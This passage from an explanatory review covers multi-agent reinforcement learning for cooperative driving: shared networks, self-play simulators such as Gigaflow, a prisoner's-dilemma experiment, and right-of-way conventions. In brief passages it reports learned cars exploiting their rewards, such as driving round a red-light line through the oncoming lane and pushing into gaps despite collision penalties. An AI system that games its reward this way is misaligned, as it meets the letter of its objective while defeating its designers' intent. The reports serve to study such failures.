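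This is central coordination, and Chen and colleagues suggest running it on a roadside computer that exchanges messages with the cars. The supervisor also predicts human drivers' behaviour with the same formulas that control them in the simulator, apart from some noise, an advantage it wouldn't have on a real road. The tests were also small, apparently 90 runs (three seeds of 30), so a true collision rate of 3 per cent could still have produced no collisions.

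### Counting human drivers

Neither CoPO nor Chen and colleagues' method rewards a car for helping a human driver. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, add a term for that:

$$R_i = \lambda_E\, r^E_i + \lambda_C \sum_j r^C_{i,j} + \lambda_S \sum_k r^S_{i,k}.$$

The first term covers the car's own driving, the second the other automated cars it can perceive, and the third the human drivers. A human driver's speed counts for more when the driver is closer, and the merging vehicle adds a bonus of 1 when it gets onto the motorway. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each group matters. Because the terms are sums, other vehicles have more total weight in the reward of a car with many neighbours than they would with CoPO's average.

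Toghi and colleagues train one network and install it in every automated car. To keep the traffic stable, they train one car for a number of runs with the others' weights frozen, then copy the new weights to all of them and repeat. This falls between joint training and a copied policy, because the learner always drives among recent copies of itself. The cars choose their actions separately but share what they perceive by radio, so they do communicate.

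The companion paper *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) removes the reward terms one at a time. Without the term for human drivers, a human driver failed to merge in most runs, even when the automated cars valued each other's progress. The network evidently learned to cooperate with copies of itself without learning to help human drivers. Toghi and colleagues also found that putting too much weight on others' progress made traffic flow worse.

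However, the scene exaggerates the benefit of altruism. Toghi and colleagues designed it so that a merge succeeds only if all the automated cars help, and a vehicle that fails to merge hits a barrier because it can't stop. On a real slip road, the vehicle could usually brake and wait.

### One learner or several

All the cars in the CoPO and COIN experiments trained together, so those results can't show what joint training adds to copying. Two smaller studies come closer to showing this.

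Samak, Samak and Krovi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles*, trained cars to cross a four-way intersection in the AutoDRIVE simulator. When one car learned and the other three followed a simple rule, the learning car crossed safely in most cases. When all four learned at once with a shared policy, they succeeded much less often, especially when success required all four to cross safely. The paper gives no success rates.

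Their cars could hardly have learned to yield, because the throttle was fixed at 80 per cent and the network controlled only the steering. The lone learner also had an easier task, since all the cars restarted together and it met nearly the same traffic each time. The four learners restarted separately, so each faced constantly changing traffic. The cars shared their positions and speeds by radio, but this evidently didn't make up for being unable to brake.

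In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*, Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) used Q-learning to train one car among rule-based drivers. Its network chose whether the car sped up, slowed down or held its speed, and the car avoided a collision in 55 of 100 test runs. They then copied this policy to all four cars at the intersection and compared it with networks trained jointly there.

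| Training | Runs without a collision | Cars reaching their goal, of four |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, Q-learning | 12% | 1.85 |
| Joint, Q-learning | 17% | 2.19 |
| Joint, PPO | 62% | 2.05 |
| Joint, PPO, random destinations | 40% | 2.04 |
| The same, with less reward for speed | 48% | 2.93 |
| The same, with a larger network | 58% | 3.08 |
| Joint, PPO, in stages | 81% | 3.14 |

The fall from 55 to 12 per cent overstates how much worse each car did, because a run with four cars counts as a success only if none of them collides. If each car independently had a 55 per cent chance, all four would be safe in only 9 per cent of runs. In fact, 46 per cent of the copies reached their goal, compared with 55 per cent for the car on its own.

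Joint training with the same algorithm gained only five points, which could easily be chance with 100 test runs. The cars still sped through the intersection, even though each received the average of all four cars' rewards. Gujgiczer and Szabó suggest that the reward for speed caused this, because one time step at high speed gave as much reward as reaching the destination.

PPO cut collisions sharply but got slightly fewer cars across than joint Q-learning, because some cars learned not to enter the intersection. Reducing the reward for speed to a tenth of its original value helped nearly one more car per run reach its goal.

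The best network learned in three stages. First, a single car practised in light traffic until it succeeded every time. Then four cars trained together without a penalty for collisions, each receiving half its own reward plus half the average reward of all four. After this, 69 per cent of runs had no collision and an average of 2.37 cars reached their goal. Adding the collision penalty in the last stage raised these figures to 81 per cent and 3.14. Gujgiczer and Szabó don't report how four copies of the first-stage policy would have driven, so it is unclear how much of the final result came from training the cars together.

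## A repeated dilemma: cooperation lost as exploration rises

In Gujgiczer and Szabó's intersection study, four cars that trained together with Q-learning did only slightly better than four copies of a car trained alone. Driving involves so much steering, braking and timing that it is hard to tell why a shared network fails to cooperate. In a simulation experiment from January 2026, 900 agents share a Q-network but repeatedly play one simple game instead of driving. The more they explore during training, the less they cooperate afterwards. The researchers blame parameter sharing, but their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that agents have little reason to cooperate when they learn among neighbours who act at random.

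### 900 agents with four neighbours each

The agents occupy a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, every agent either cooperates or defects in a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In the usual notation, the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The table gives the agent's own payoff.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1 | $-D_r$ |
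| **Agent defects** | $1 + D_g$ | 0 |

Here $D_g$ is what a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator, and $D_r$ is what the cooperator loses. Each agent receives its own reward. In any single round, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the neighbour does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers varied $D_r$, the severity of the dilemma, between 0.10 and 0.40.

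Cooperation can still be worthwhile when the game repeats, because neighbours can punish a defector in later rounds. Each agent observes its own last action and those of its four neighbours, five bits in total. But it chooses one action for all four neighbours, so it can't punish one without also hurting the other three, who may then retaliate.

All the agents use one network with a single hidden layer of 96 units, and they store their experience in one replay memory. The memory holds 90,000 transitions, which cover only the last 100 steps. The agents explore by choosing the better-rated action more often, with a probability that depends on a temperature $\tau$:

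$$\pi(\text{cooperate}\mid o) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[Q(o,C)-Q(o,D)]/\tau\big)}.$$

If the network rates cooperation 0.2 higher than defection, an agent cooperates 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 60 per cent at 0.5.

The temperature falls in a straight line over 95,000 training steps. The researchers summarise each schedule by $B$, the average temperature over its first half. After training, they switch learning off and record the share of cooperative actions over another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. They run each setting 30 times.

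### What happened as exploration rose

With $D_r = 0.25$, cooperation stayed fairly high up to $B = 0.2$, then declined steadily. Cooperation also fell as the dilemma became harsher. The more agents explored, the milder the dilemma had to be for them to still cooperate 55 per cent of the time.

The decline also appeared with 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with other network sizes, discount factors and optimisers. Larger replay memories raised cooperation at low exploration, so outdated experience is unlikely to be the main cause.

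The researchers trace the decline to patterns of activity in the network's hidden layer. At low exploration, the patterns that accompany cooperation and defection are partly separated. At high exploration, the patterns spread out and the cooperative ones shrink into a few unstable regions. The average gap between the two actions' values also falls towards zero, although the values stay within bounds. On this account, agents in different situations push the shared weights in conflicting directions until the network no longer separates the two actions.

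The network can't be short of capacity. Five bits allow only 32 different observations, so it has to learn just 64 values, and 96 hidden units are more than enough for that. The blurred patterns may also be a result of the small gap between the values rather than its cause. The hidden layer responds to the observation before the agent picks an action, so if the agent cooperates half the time and defects half the time on the same observation, the same pattern accompanies both actions. A small gap therefore makes the patterns overlap, whatever caused the gap to shrink.

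If the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting vanished, agents would choose at random and cooperate about half the time. For cooperation to fall to 20 per cent at the test temperature, the network's value for defection must be about 0.14 higher. Some of the measured decline could therefore come from random choice between actions with similar values, rather than a preference for defection. Testing the agents with greedy actions would settle this. The researchers report the same decline in such a test, but they describe setting the temperature to 1, which by their formula makes the choices more random.

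### Is sharing the cause?

To test their explanation, the researchers randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90 and gave each group its own network. As exploration rose, the severity of the dilemma that these groups could tolerate fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered, whereas it only fell when all agents shared one network.

However, the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. The researchers had to define collapse as cooperation below 15 per cent for the groups, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. They argue that only the trends matter, but the lower threshold makes the recovery hard to interpret. If strong exploration left the groups' networks choosing almost at random, their agents would move towards cooperating half the time, which would look like a recovery from 15 per cent.

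Grouping also changes several things at once. Each network learns from a tenth as many agents, and because the groups are random, only about one in ten of an agent's neighbours runs the same network, instead of all four. Dividing the grid into ten solid blocks would have kept most neighbours on the same network and separated these effects. The researchers write that the failure disappears without parameter sharing, but agents within each group still share parameters. They also write that collapse persists despite grouping when exploration is high.

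The groups' low starting point suggests that sharing helped the agents cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with two players who share one table of values and remember one round. If both always defect and the table starts with an optimistic value for cooperating, the poor payoffs lower the value of defecting until it falls below the value of cooperating. Because the players use the same table, they then switch in the same round and both receive the reward for mutual cooperation, whereas a player who switched alone would be exploited.

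Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with suitable starting values and little exploration, such players are very likely to stop always defecting. They can settle on a rule called Pavlov, under which a player cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and otherwise defects. If one player then defects by mistake, both defect once and then cooperate again.

Exploration undermines this rule even though a table has no hidden layer to blur. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a player takes the action it rates lower. In the experiments, a lone defector gains 0.2 at once, while mutual cooperation is worth 1.6 more per round than mutual defection. From their equations, Pavlov can sustain itself only if

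$$\gamma\,(1-2\varepsilon)\,(1.6-3.6\,\varepsilon) > 0.2.$$

The left side is the future benefit of staying coordinated with the other player, and the right side is the immediate gain from defecting. With a discount factor of 0.6, the left side is 0.96 without exploration and 0.32 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It reaches zero well before $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where both players act purely at random and always defecting is the only stable rule.

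The players never learned to cooperate at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Bertrand and colleagues say this is because Pavlov is no longer stable there, but the stability inequality holds up to about $\varepsilon = 0.26$. The noise may have stopped the players from learning Pavlov, even though it could still have been stable once they had learned it.

The inequality is the same for two players with separate tables. If neighbours act at random, cooperating now does little to make them cooperate later, so it makes sense to defect. An agent with its own network should also learn to defect. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations in which players with separate tables mostly cooperate, so sharing isn't necessary for cooperation either.

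### Telling the network how far training has got

The same five bits can mean different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may be reliable partners late in training, but early on they may have cooperated by chance. Each agent's observation therefore also includes the current temperature and a coarse indicator of training progress.

The temperature alone raised cooperation slightly at low and moderate exploration but lowered it at high exploration. The progress indicator helped a lot, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. All 900 agents still shared one network in this test, which is the strongest evidence in the experiment that sharing alone doesn't cause the decline.

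It is unclear why both signals were needed. The temperature falls linearly, so within a single run it already indicates how far training has progressed. The second signal probably helped by making this information easier for the network to use.

The idea of adding such signals comes from Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who worked with units that fight as a team in the game StarCraft. The signals let a network distinguish old experience from new. Foerster and colleagues also proposed giving each stored transition a weight,

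$$w = \prod_{j\neq i}\frac{\pi_j^{\text{now}}(a_j\mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{then}}(a_j\mid s)},$$

which compares how likely the other agents' actions are now with how likely they were at the time. Suppose a car on the main lane used to make room for a merging car 10 per cent of the time and now does so 50 per cent of the time. A stored merge in which it made room gets a weight of 5, and one in which it held its speed gets 0.56. With many cars the weights become erratic. If twenty other cars have each become only 20 per cent more likely to act as they did, the weight is 38.

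The temperature schedule may also explain the lost cooperation. Training stops when the temperature reaches its minimum, so agents that start with more exploration have less time to learn among predictable neighbours. For example, the temperature is below 0.2 for the last 15,000 steps if it falls from 1 to 0.05, but for nearly the last 41,000 if it falls from 0.4 to 0.05.

The researchers rule out insufficient training because the values had settled, but they don't report training for longer at a low temperature. A deep network that Bertrand and colleagues trained against itself did recover from heavy early exploration. Its exploration rate fell from 50 to 1 per cent, and it reached the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

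### Who plays with whom

The researchers also replaced the grid with other patterns of connections. When every agent still had four neighbours, whether connected in clusters or at random, cooperation declined almost exactly as it had on the grid. In a small-world network, which combines local links with a few long-distance ones, cooperation was low even with little exploration.

They suggest that the long-distance links prevented local cooperation from forming. But a random network also consists largely of long-distance links, and agents cooperated as much there as on the grid. The uneven number of neighbours may have mattered more. In a small-world network with four neighbours on average, some agents can have three and others six, which doesn't suit an observation with four places for neighbours.

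### Failure with hardly any exploration

A shared Q-network can also fail when agents rarely act at random. In the navigation experiment described earlier, Yamaguchi cut the exploration rate by 2 per cent per episode, from 100 per cent to a minimum of 1 per cent, which it reached after about 230 of up to 1,500 episodes. The agents still failed on large or crowded grids. They had no incentive to defect, since each earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.005 per step.

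Yamaguchi distinguishes coordinated, fragile and jammed phases. Sixteen agents on a 16-by-16 grid soon learned to arrive at about the same time. Eighteen agents on a 24-by-24 grid repeatedly learned this, lost it and relearned it. On larger or more crowded grids, agents became stuck in poor habits. The boundaries between the phases are partly a matter of definition. They depend on the 60th percentile of the 19 conditions tested, so adding more small grids would have moved them.

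The rule for ending an episode may also have made large teams look worse. An episode ends when the agents' total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. With four agents, the threshold is 3.2, so all four must arrive. With eight, it is 6.4, so seven quick arrivals are enough, and the episode can end in failure while the eighth agent is still on its way. If the same rule applied during testing, many larger teams failed only because the episode ended early.

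Removing the identifiers made the value errors steadier but eliminated coordination. Success became equally likely at every density, and the fragile phase disappeared. Yamaguchi tested this only on the two smaller grids, with 25 seeds instead of 50. Yamaguchi's explanation is that identical agents face the same surroundings, so the drift caused by their changing policies cancels out. But surroundings that are the same for every agent can still change over time. The updates also became larger, often several times larger, so the steadier value errors didn't mean that learning was more stable.

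### From the grid to the road

Sharing parameters probably helped in the dilemma because the best outcome requires neighbours to do the same thing, and agents that share a network tend to switch together. At a motorway merge, cars often need to do different things, so those sharing a network depend on differences in what they observe to act differently.

But richer observations don't solve the problem of exploration. A car can measure a neighbour's speed precisely and still not know whether the neighbour is braking to make room or braking at random. The very high exploration rate in the 2018 motorway simulation would have caused this problem. Most of the later driving experiments used PPO, which usually makes the policy less random as it improves, but none of the dilemma experiments tested PPO.

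A team reward, which gives both players the sum of their payoffs, would remove the temptation to defect. Cooperating with a defector would raise the total at every severity tested, and cooperating with a cooperator would raise it whenever $D_g$ is below $1 + D_r$. Random neighbours would then make the benefit of cooperating harder to detect without making defection the better choice.

Cooperation may be harder to learn for cars trained on individual rewards than it was for the grid agents. Each grid agent meets the same four neighbours for 100,000 steps, so a favour can be returned, but a driver who lets someone merge will probably never meet that person again. However, the risk of a crash gives even a selfish car a reason to give way, and the dilemma has no comparable risk.

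## City driving learned among copies, each car rewarded for itself

Cars can learn much of their cooperation from the risk of a crash, which the repeated dilemma lacks. Since 2025, several groups have trained city-driving networks by self-play, with copies of the network driving the other vehicles and each car rewarded only for its own trip. The most extensively trained of these networks can merge, take turns and clear jams, and it averaged 3 million km between incidents in simulated towns full of its own copies. But such cars develop their own rules about who goes first. In a study from Tartu, Estonia, cars met at junctions 63 times without colliding, but they apparently ignored the markings that gave one of them priority.

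### A trillion steps of traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world holds between one and 150 road users. The Apple team trained a network in it with PPO for just under ten days. In that time the cars covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and produced a trillion transitions. The roads came from eight synthetic town maps with 136 km of lanes, which the team stretched, sheared and flipped into 128 variants. The team used no recordings of human drivers and scripted no situations.

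One policy network with 3 million weights drives everything from heavy trucks to road users the size of a pedestrian. Each agent receives the position, speed and size of up to 20 others within 200 m, along with the nearby road, the traffic lights and its own route. It doesn't receive the others' destinations or any messages from them. As the network improves, so does the traffic each agent faces, which *TerraZero* (2026), a later simulator project, describes as an automatic curriculum.

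The network learns little from most driving, which is uneventful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded every transition whose advantage was below 1 per cent of a running estimate of the largest advantage. This removed about 80 per cent of the data on average. The remaining data came largely from moments when one action was clearly better or worse than expected, such as a close call at a merge. In a shorter training run without this filter, cars ran out of time on up to 5 per cent of their goals.

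### Why a selfish car waits

Each car's reward is a sum of terms for its own trip:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + R_{\text{collision}} + R_{\text{off-road}} + R_{\text{comfort}} + R_{\text{lane}} + R_{\text{velocity}} + R_{\text{reverse}} + R_{\text{stop-line}} + R_{\text{time}}$$

Each car's reward does not depend on any other car's progress. A car earns 1 for reaching a waypoint and loses $\alpha + 0.1v$ for a collision at $v$ m/s, where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 3. The other terms penalise leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a line at a red light, and reward keeping to the lane and moving faster than 2.5 m/s.

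A car may still do better to wait. Suppose it has nearly reached a waypoint and can either push through a gap now or wait ten seconds, which is 33 steps. With the discount factor of 0.999, the delay takes about 3 per cent off the reward for arriving, and the car loses about 0.025 in reward for moving. Waiting reduces its total reward by about 0.06, while a crash at 10 m/s reduces it by between 1 and 4, depending on the car's collision weight. A car with the lowest weight should wait if the risk of a crash from pushing in is above roughly 6 per cent, and a car with the highest if it is above 1.5 per cent.

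With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the 2018 motorway simulation, a delay of 33 steps would cut the reward for arriving by 97 per cent, and a car would accept far greater risks to avoid the delay. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used 0.999 and still worried that cars would be impatient. They kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, so that a car with a substantial penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. They also switched off the small time penalty for stationary cars, to make them more willing to wait.

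### One network, many kinds of driver

At the start of each run, every car draws its own reward weights at random. It receives them as an extra input $c_i$, so the shared policy becomes

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_i, c_i).$$

A car with a low collision weight drives aggressively, and one with a low weight for red lights is more likely to run them. A few will even drive against traffic. After training, the designers can choose a driving style by setting $c_i$, without changing the network.

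Cars do not observe each other's weights, so each must deal with neighbours whose priorities it doesn't know. The weights also make a difference when two otherwise identical cars meet at a merge, because a bold car and a cautious one have different inputs and can act differently. Since the weights are private and independent, they don't coordinate the cars' first choices. But they stay the same throughout the run, so the bold car tends to keep going and the cautious one can respond to its motion.

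Random weights alone don't produce drivers who make mistakes, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added cars that did. Up to 5 per cent of cars occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. The network did not learn from these cars' experience, but it had to drive among them. The aim was to train a driver that would stay safe even when others didn't cooperate.

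### Merging took a long time to learn

To track how cooperation developed, the team set up a scenario in which an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. They ran it 100 times at each stage of training, with copies of the network driving all the cars.

| Transitions in training | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided crashes, but only cars on the right got through |
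| 5 billion | Began to merge, though cars from the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All got through reliably |

A harder scene, in which three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, took the full trillion. In ordinary training traffic, the cars also took turns at merges, drove through crowded roundabouts, got out of occasional gridlock and turned around to avoid accidents.

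This timetable casts doubt on some of the earlier intersection results. The cars in the CoPO experiments, which did better when rewarded for their neighbours' progress, trained for only about 55 hours of simulated traffic. Even if every car's hours are counted separately, Gigaflow's network had tens of thousands of times as much experience. More practice might have produced some of CoPO's gains without changing the reward. This remains a guess, because the two projects also differed in their roads, controls and inputs.

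The staged merge is a limited test of cooperation because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported whether each car got past the obstruction, but not how many got past per hour. Gigaflow's cars may have entered the bottleneck as soon as they safely could, rather than holding back as the cars on the simulated Bay Bridge did.

### Three million kilometres among copies

The network beat earlier systems on three standard benchmarks without further training. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded city traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. On Waymax, built on Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.2 on the team's own measure, compared with at most 94.3 for earlier systems. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored between 92 and 99, although it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's towns. In all these tests, the network drives a single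 car among vehicles that follow other rules, so the scores show little about how copies treat each other.

The figure of 3 million km comes from traffic made up entirely of copies. For this test, the team put 50 cars in each world, gave them all cautious reward weights and restored ordinary traffic lights. They removed the noise in the cars' motion and added 10 cm to each side of the vehicle dimensions given to the network. The cars also made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Under these conditions, a car drove for an average of 17.5 years before hitting something or leaving the road.

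For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers overall, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The human figures come from roads with drunk, distracted and impatient drivers, whereas every simulated car met only careful drivers with the same habits as its own. The simulated cars' distance and driving time also imply an average speed of about 20 km/h. The result is good evidence that cars with individual rewards can learn to avoid hitting each other for a very long time, but it is not an estimate of how safe the network would be on a real street.

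### Recorded road layouts

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used real road layouts and far less computing power. Their scenes come from Waymo's recordings, and up to 64 cars start where the recorded vehicles did. Each has 9 seconds to reach the place where its human-driven counterpart ended up. One shared network with about 50,000 weights drives them all. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road.

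After a day of training on one graphics processor, 99.8 per cent of cars reached their goals in 10,000 new scenes. About 0.4 per cent collided and 0.3 per cent left the road. These averages include many cars that started next to their goals. Among cars that had to move more than 2 m, 99.4 per cent arrived, 0.5 per cent collided and 0.6 per cent left the road. A collision rate of 0.5 per cent in nine seconds is roughly one crash every half hour of driving. About 9 per cent of the scenes contained at least one failure.

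Collision rates were highest at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes, where a car had to let another pass or make room for it. Roundabouts accounted for 15 per cent of the scenes with the highest rates. The deadline also led to more collisions, because cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past others. The reward can favour this, since a car that scrapes another once and still arrives earns $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, while a car that waits and runs out of time earns nothing.

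The scenes left out traffic lights, pedestrians and cyclists, and each car vanished when it reached its goal, which cleared the way for the rest. They therefore tested crash avoidance more than driving in continuous traffic. Training can be made much more efficient, though. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) used the same simulator but chose scenes by how much the network could still learn from them. The network reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion steps sooner than with scenes drawn at random.

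### A real city's map

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu, tried to build a system like Gigaflow that could eventually drive in their own city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports the failures unusually frankly. They trained the system on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each run uses a 200 m square with 32 vehicles, a tenth of them parked, as well as additional stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The rewards largely follow Gigaflow's, including the random weights.

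They compared two network designs of about 600,000 weights each. The first, Deep Sets, condenses all the objects of one kind into a single summary and has a memory of earlier moments. The second, a Transformer, relates each object to every other but receives only the present moment. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one processor. In that time, the Deep Sets network completed 630 years of driving and the Transformer 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

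| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The CARLA score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for infractions. The Transformer completed between 67 and 84 per cent of its routes, and its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It lost most of its points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking rules about signs and lights. Some of these failures happened because the roads were unfamiliar, since the Tartu networks, unlike Gigaflow, had not trained on versions of the CARLA maps.

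### Which traffic rules the cars learned

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of them, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had learned to yield when there was a risk of a crash, which is the main purpose of the rule, but they had no reason to stop at an empty junction because the reward didn't include stop signs.

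Gigaflow's cars committed almost no stop-sign violations, but the Gigaflow paper is inconsistent about whether the reward penalised such violations. The main text includes stop signs among the penalties, while the detailed formula includes only red lights. The low violation rate therefore may not show that the rule emerged from more training.

The red-light violations had a different cause. Of 110 that the Tartu team inspected, about 84 per cent happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator didn't. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove round the line through the oncoming lane. The line covers only the lane that enters the junction, so the car ran the light without being penalised.

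At the settings used in testing, the penalty is 0.25 per second for driving straight against a lane and 1 for crossing a red line, so taking this detour for one second incurs a quarter of the penalty for openly running the light. Gigaflow's strongest penalty for driving against traffic is about the same at 10 m/s, yet its cars rarely ran red lights. Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

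The cars learned some lawful habits without a specific reward for them. In 128 staged turns that began in the wrong lane, the car moved to the correct lane before turning in all but one. For left turns, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand. The cars needed no penalty for turning from the wrong lane, perhaps because such a turn would have cut across the path of other cars.

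The cars did not learn to give way at junctions as the law requires. The team staged 63 meetings between two copies, one on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line, timed so that they would collide if both kept a constant speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the meetings and the car on the side road in only 41 per cent. With 63 meetings, that split is close enough to even that priority may have had no effect.

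The researchers then hid the line from the cars, and the outcome changed in only one meeting. The same car yielded in the other 62, so something else the cars observed, such as their positions or speeds, must have decided the order, rather than luck. Cars that share a network need small differences like these to break ties at a merge. This worked perfectly between copies, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to have to stop.

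### Relying on the other driver

The Tartu networks had trouble when other vehicles did not cooperate. In some CARLA runs, the network's car pulled out to pass the vehicle ahead while another came towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again. The oncoming car followed CARLA's own rules and could not resolve the standoff, while the network had presumably learned among copies that could move aside. In 11 per cent of the 56 Waymax failures that the team examined, the network's car entered another vehicle's lane and was hit from the side or behind. A copy of the network would probably have braked.

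In data from the last part of training, safety depended on both drivers. Each car had a random collision weight between 0 and 1. Pairs of careless drivers, both with weights below 0.1, made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions, and 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one careless driver. These figures imply that a pair with one careless driver was between three and four times as likely to collide as a pair with none, and a pair with two was about thirteen times as likely. If one driver was careless, the other's level of care made little difference.

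Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on others' cooperation. They don't test this separately, but the failures are consistent with it. Their training included careless cars, but apparently none like those in Gigaflow's training that failed to detect others or braked at random. Gigaflow's cars never became blocked on the CARLA routes. Adding such erratic drivers to the Tartu training and counting the standoffs again would show whether these drivers explain the difference.

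The Tartu cars also received exact positions for everything around them, which no real car has. Earlier self-play projects did the same because rendering camera images was too slow, as Yin et al. (2026) explain in *Pictura*. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* by first training a small network on exact positions, with a method adapted from Gigaflow. They then had a second network drive every car from simplified camera views, and trained it to imitate the routes the first would have chosen. Finally, they adapted its vision to real images. On a benchmark with photorealistic scenes, the second network scored 38.5 out of 100, slightly above the 38.1 scored by the best network trained on human driving. It completed only half of its routes on average, so exact positions had made the task a good deal easier.

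### Cooperation or convention

When one of these cars lets another go first, it is not sacrificing anything for the other's benefit. Based on the rough estimates above, these are the rewards when two cars meet at a junction, with car 1's first.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −2, −2 | 1, 0.94 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 0.94, 1 | 0.90, 0.90 |

Each car does best by doing the opposite of the other, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Either order is stable, so the cars need a convention, like driving on the right, for choosing one. Once all the copies follow it, a car that breaks it mostly harms itself.

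The same table shows that without a shared convention, two careful drivers would tend to get stuck, much as the Tartu cars did when they faced CARLA's cars. If both cars chose at random and neither could gain by changing its odds, each would go only about 3 per cent of the time, and both would wait in 93 per cent of meetings.

The distinction matters most where waiting helps only others, as it can before a bottleneck. Individual rewards did improve traffic at the motorway merge, but they do not guarantee that a car will wait when only others benefit, and none of these projects measured whether cars do.

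When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb by a crosswalk in the Tartu tests, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes, although it received no reward for giving way. It may have stopped to avoid a collision, since the pedestrians in training walked fixed paths without looking and might step out at any time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car usually passed behind without stopping, but in 15 per cent of cases it drove across in front.

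In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own reward. All three types share the part of the network that interprets the scene but have separate parts for choosing actions. Cars are penalized twice as much for hitting a pedestrian as for other collisions. On 80 difficult scenes, many involving pedestrians, the resulting car scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 54.2 for one trained among other learning cars and scripted pedestrians. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the gain was 3.5 points. Adding more copies of the same kind of driver may help less. *DriveZero* (2026) reports no consistent gain from using the car's policy to drive up to ten other vehicles.

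Chang and colleagues also found that pedestrians rewarded only individually increasingly walked in groups, and in the same direction, as the crowd grew from 64 to 1,024. They compared this with pedestrians who stood still and faced random directions. That comparison rules out crowding alone as the cause, but not shared pavements and crossings, which would line people up even if they ignored each other. A better comparison would have sent pedestrians along the same routes without letting them react to each other.

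They expect that richer right-of-way rules may not emerge unless the simulator or the reward includes them, which agrees with the results from Tartu. A penalty for driving through a junction on red would close the loophole in the oncoming lane, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has properly yielded, so yielding is harder to reward. They suggest learning such behaviour from people instead, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do by adding a little human data to self-play.

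## Driving among cars and people that do not run the same network

A car that trains only among copies of itself meets one kind of driver, so it can fail with others in two ways. It may follow a convention that they don't, or it may count on them to brake or move aside as its copies would. In busy recorded scenes, one self-play network caused collisions in 0.5 per cent of runs among its copies, but in 3.6 to 5.1 per cent among other simulated drivers that could react to it. In a separate study, a car caused two-thirds fewer collisions in replayed human traffic when half an hour of recorded human driving was added to its self-play training.

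### Two ways to pass

Two cars meet head-on in a narrow, unmarked street. Each can steer to its own right or left. They pass safely if both choose the same side, and crash otherwise. The first number in each cell is car 1's reward.

| | Car 2 steers right | Car 2 steers left |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 steers right** | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Car 1 steers left** | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |

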